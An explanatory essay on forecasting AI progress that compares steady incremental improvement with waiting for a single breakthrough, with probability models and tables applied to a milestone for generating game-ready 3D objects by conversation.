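Sometimes one weakness makes a whole system useless for a task. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls such a weakness a "reverse salient" in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing). People see the failures and conclude that AI will never manage the task. Then a company fixes the weakness, and the whole system suddenly improves. Mollick's example is Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, which combines a good image model with a language model that directs it and looks up information.

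Suppose a generated game prop has to pass four independent checks: shape, surface, mesh structure and fidelity to the request. A tool's props pass each of the first three 90% of the time but the last only 20% of the time, so about 15% pass all four. Making the shapes perfect would raise that to only 16%, while improving fidelity to 90% would raise it to 66%.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses similar reasoning to argue that a large jump in general ability is unlikely. If AI needs solutions to several problems at once, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one solution can substitute for another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and their ups and downs partly cancel out. A jump can still happen when only one bottleneck is left, as with the game prop. This is much more likely for a narrow milestone than for general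 ability, which has many parts.

In a 2026 talk, Mollick said that AI mostly improves steadily, but he called the arrival of reasoning models a "sudden leap" on tasks AI had been bad at. He still thought AI was terrible at writing long fiction.

### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied it.

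The reports were largely right about one method, training ever larger models on ever more text. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores, it was 0.49 units above GPT-4, which had come out almost two years earlier. At the frontier's average pace, the gain would have been about 1.1 units. Less than six months later, GPT-5, which could also reason at length, added another 0.56.

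The lull in overall progress had ended before most people heard about it. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, two months before the reports, and Epoch AI later dated the speed-up to April 2024. A forecaster in November could see that an old method was slowing and that a new one was already producing large gains in mathematics and programming, and those gains turned out to matter much more than the slowdown.

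Ge and colleagues conclude more cautiously that nothing guarantees another such rescue. The next obstacle could be a shortage of training data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, though they think simulations and AI-generated data might replace it.

### A clear path or a leap?

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 and found that they disagreed about whether AI could learn to do AI research without another breakthrough. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. One company researcher described overcoming such obstacles as a "quantum leap".

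One professor saw no obstacle, describing AI research as a huge search through possible designs that AI could carry out given enough computing power. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the field, partly because even people often can't tell in advance which ideas will do so.

These two people may have been thinking about different parts of the job. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying out experiments, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two interviewees thought judging ideas was the difficult part, since AI can already produce plenty of them.

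Progress since then fits the clear-path view better, at least for carrying out work. One company researcher guessed that AI needed five more doublings, at about four months each, to reach a 40-hour time horizon, which would have taken until spring 2027. If the third-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, AI reached it by September 2026. But time horizons are weak evidence of whether AI can come up with research ideas, which was the skeptics' main concern.

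### Waiting for one breakthrough or nine small steps

A simple model shows how much this disagreement matters for a date. Its numbers are an illustration, not estimates for any real milestone.

Suppose a milestone needs one breakthrough, which is equally likely to come in any month and takes 18 months on average. The chance that it has arrived after t months is:

> P(arrived by t) = 1 − e^(−t/18)

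Now suppose the milestone needs nine small steps instead, one after another. Each step works like the breakthrough but takes only two months on average, so the total is also 18 months. The chance of having finished by month t is:

> P(finished by t) = 1 − e^(−t/2) × [ 1 + (t/2) + (t/2)²/2! + … + (t/2)⁸/8! ]

| | One breakthrough | Nine small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 18 months | 18 months |
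| 10% chance by | 2 months | 11 months |
| 50% chance by | 12 months | 17 months |
| 90% chance by | 41 months | 26 months |

When a milestone takes nine steps, some take longer than expected and others less, so the delays partly cancel out. When it depends on a single breakthrough, no other step can make up for a delay, so even a forecaster who knows the average wait exactly has to give an 80% interval more than three years wide.

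A quiet year also changes the forecast differently in each case. If the milestone needs nine steps, people have probably completed some of them during the year, and the average further wait falls to about seven and a half months. If it needs one breakthrough, the average further wait is still 18 months. Leicht worries that policymakers will treat a plateau as proof that earlier warnings were wrong. In this model that would be a mistake, because a quiet year doesn't lengthen the expected wait in either case.

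The total number of milestones reached can grow steadily even if the timing of each one depends on luck. If 100 milestones each depend on a separate, independent breakthrough, with an average wait of 18 months, about 49 will arrive in the first year, and the number will usually be between 39 and 59. A forecaster could therefore predict the total fairly well but would have little idea when any particular milestone would arrive. If many milestones depend on the same breakthrough, the total will rise in bursts, as happened when reasoning models improved at mathematics and programming together.

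### A forecast that allows for both

Forecasters rarely know which kind of process they face, so they can give some weight to each. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 60% likely that the milestone needs nine small steps and 40% likely that it needs one breakthrough. The chance of arrival within a year is 15% in the first case and 49% in the second:

> 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 49% = about 29%

The 80% interval for the combined forecast runs from about 5 to 30 months. If the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecaster should update the weights using Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the chance of having waited this long if that explanation were true. After three years, that chance is 13.5% for a breakthrough and only 0.7% for nine steps:

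> weight on the breakthrough = (0.4 × 13.5%) ÷ (0.4 × 13.5% + 0.6 × 0.7%) = about 93%

| Time without the milestone | Weight on one breakthrough | Chance in the next year | Average further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 29% | 18 months |
| 1 year | 29% | 72% | 10.5 months |
| 2 years | 53% | 71% | 11.5 months |
| 3 years | 93% | 52% | 17 months |

The first quiet year makes the breakthrough explanation less likely, because a breakthrough was much more likely than nine steps to have happened by then. The forecaster should then expect the milestone fairly soon. By the third quiet year, the breakthrough explanation has nearly all the probability, and the average further wait is almost back where it started, at about a year and a half.

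This forecast is probably too optimistic after a long lull, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the average wait for a breakthrough. Three quiet years should also raise the suspicion that the true average is much longer than 18 months. Yin and Wang's results point the same way. In their model, if Q attempts have failed since the last record, the chance of a new record within the next w attempts is roughly:

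> w / (Q + w)

This has the same form as the version of Lindy's Law that Scott Alexander used to estimate when a trend will end. If people make the same number of attempts every year, the chance of a record in the fourth year after three quiet ones is 25%. If attempts double every year, the chance is 53%, because the fourth year has more attempts than the first three combined. A lull is therefore more worrying when many people have been trying hard to end it. Some tasks are also harder than others, which may explain part of the pattern.

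Weighting the two processes at 60% and 40% assumes that only one of them determines when the milestone arrives. If the milestone needs both the nine steps and the breakthrough, and they proceed independently, the chance of reaching it within a year drops to 7%. If either is enough, the chance rises to 57%. A forecaster should therefore ask how the obstacles combine before choosing weights.

### Which obstacles stand in the way of the 3D milestone?

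The draft question in the first section is whether untrained people can make game-ready objects by conversation, with at least 80 of 100 passing inspection. Steady work should fix some of the remaining faults. Developers can measure holes in a mesh, excess triangles, low resolution, waiting times and prices, and can make small improvements in each with every version. Mesh structure probably belongs in this group too, since Meshy and Tripo are already improving it.

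Users of Meshy and Marble had the most trouble with requests about proportion, layout and quantity. Control over these may need a new method, because more detail or a larger collection of training objects won't necessarily teach a system to follow exact instructions about space. Changing one part of an object while leaving the rest alone is a similar problem.

The new method might just be a better combination of existing ones. A language model could write down the measurements, send them to a shape generator, check the result and send back corrections, much as Nano Banana Pro uses a language model to direct an image model. 3AGameFactory's coding agent is a step toward this. If such systems can judge shapes accurately, the remaining work is mostly engineering. Otherwise, somebody may have to invent a better way to connect language with geometry, and nobody can predict with much confidence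 when that will happen.

Text-to-3D has had three important changes of method in about four years: borrowed image models, generators trained on 3D data, and language models that build with code. That gives some reason for optimism, though important changes are easier to pick out in hindsight. For single, motionless props, it seems reasonable to put more weight on steady work than on a lone breakthrough. For full scenes, a breakthrough deserves more weight, because scenes depend much more on layout.

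The test also requires nearly everything to work at once, so the date depends on the obstacle that takes longest to overcome. A forecast based on average improvement across all the obstacles will be too early.

### Signs that should move the forecast

Some developments would justify changing the date or the width of the interval:

- The pass rate rises by similar amounts in several yearly tests that use the same rules. This favours steady work and justifies a narrower interval.
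- Visual quality keeps improving, but the pass rate stays flat because of the same one or two faults. This favours a missing method and calls for a wider interval with a later end.
- A new system handles layout or exact edits well, even if its objects look worse than those of the best tools. This should bring the date forward, especially if its advantage grows with larger models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that important methods can look unimpressive in small tests.
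- General-purpose language models get much better at judging size and position in pictures. This would help any tool that uses them to direct a shape generator.
- Many well-funded teams work on the same fault for two years without success. This should move the date later, by more than if few people had tried.
- Investors cut funding, or the growth of computing power slows sharply. This should move the date later under either explanation, because steady improvements and new methods both depend on experiments.
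- A developer delays or pauses a release. This should move the date of the product and of routine use, but hardly affects a first demonstration unless training stops too.

A promotional video should change the forecast very little, because the developer chose what to show. A single disappointing model should also change it very little, unless other developers using the same method are getting stuck too.
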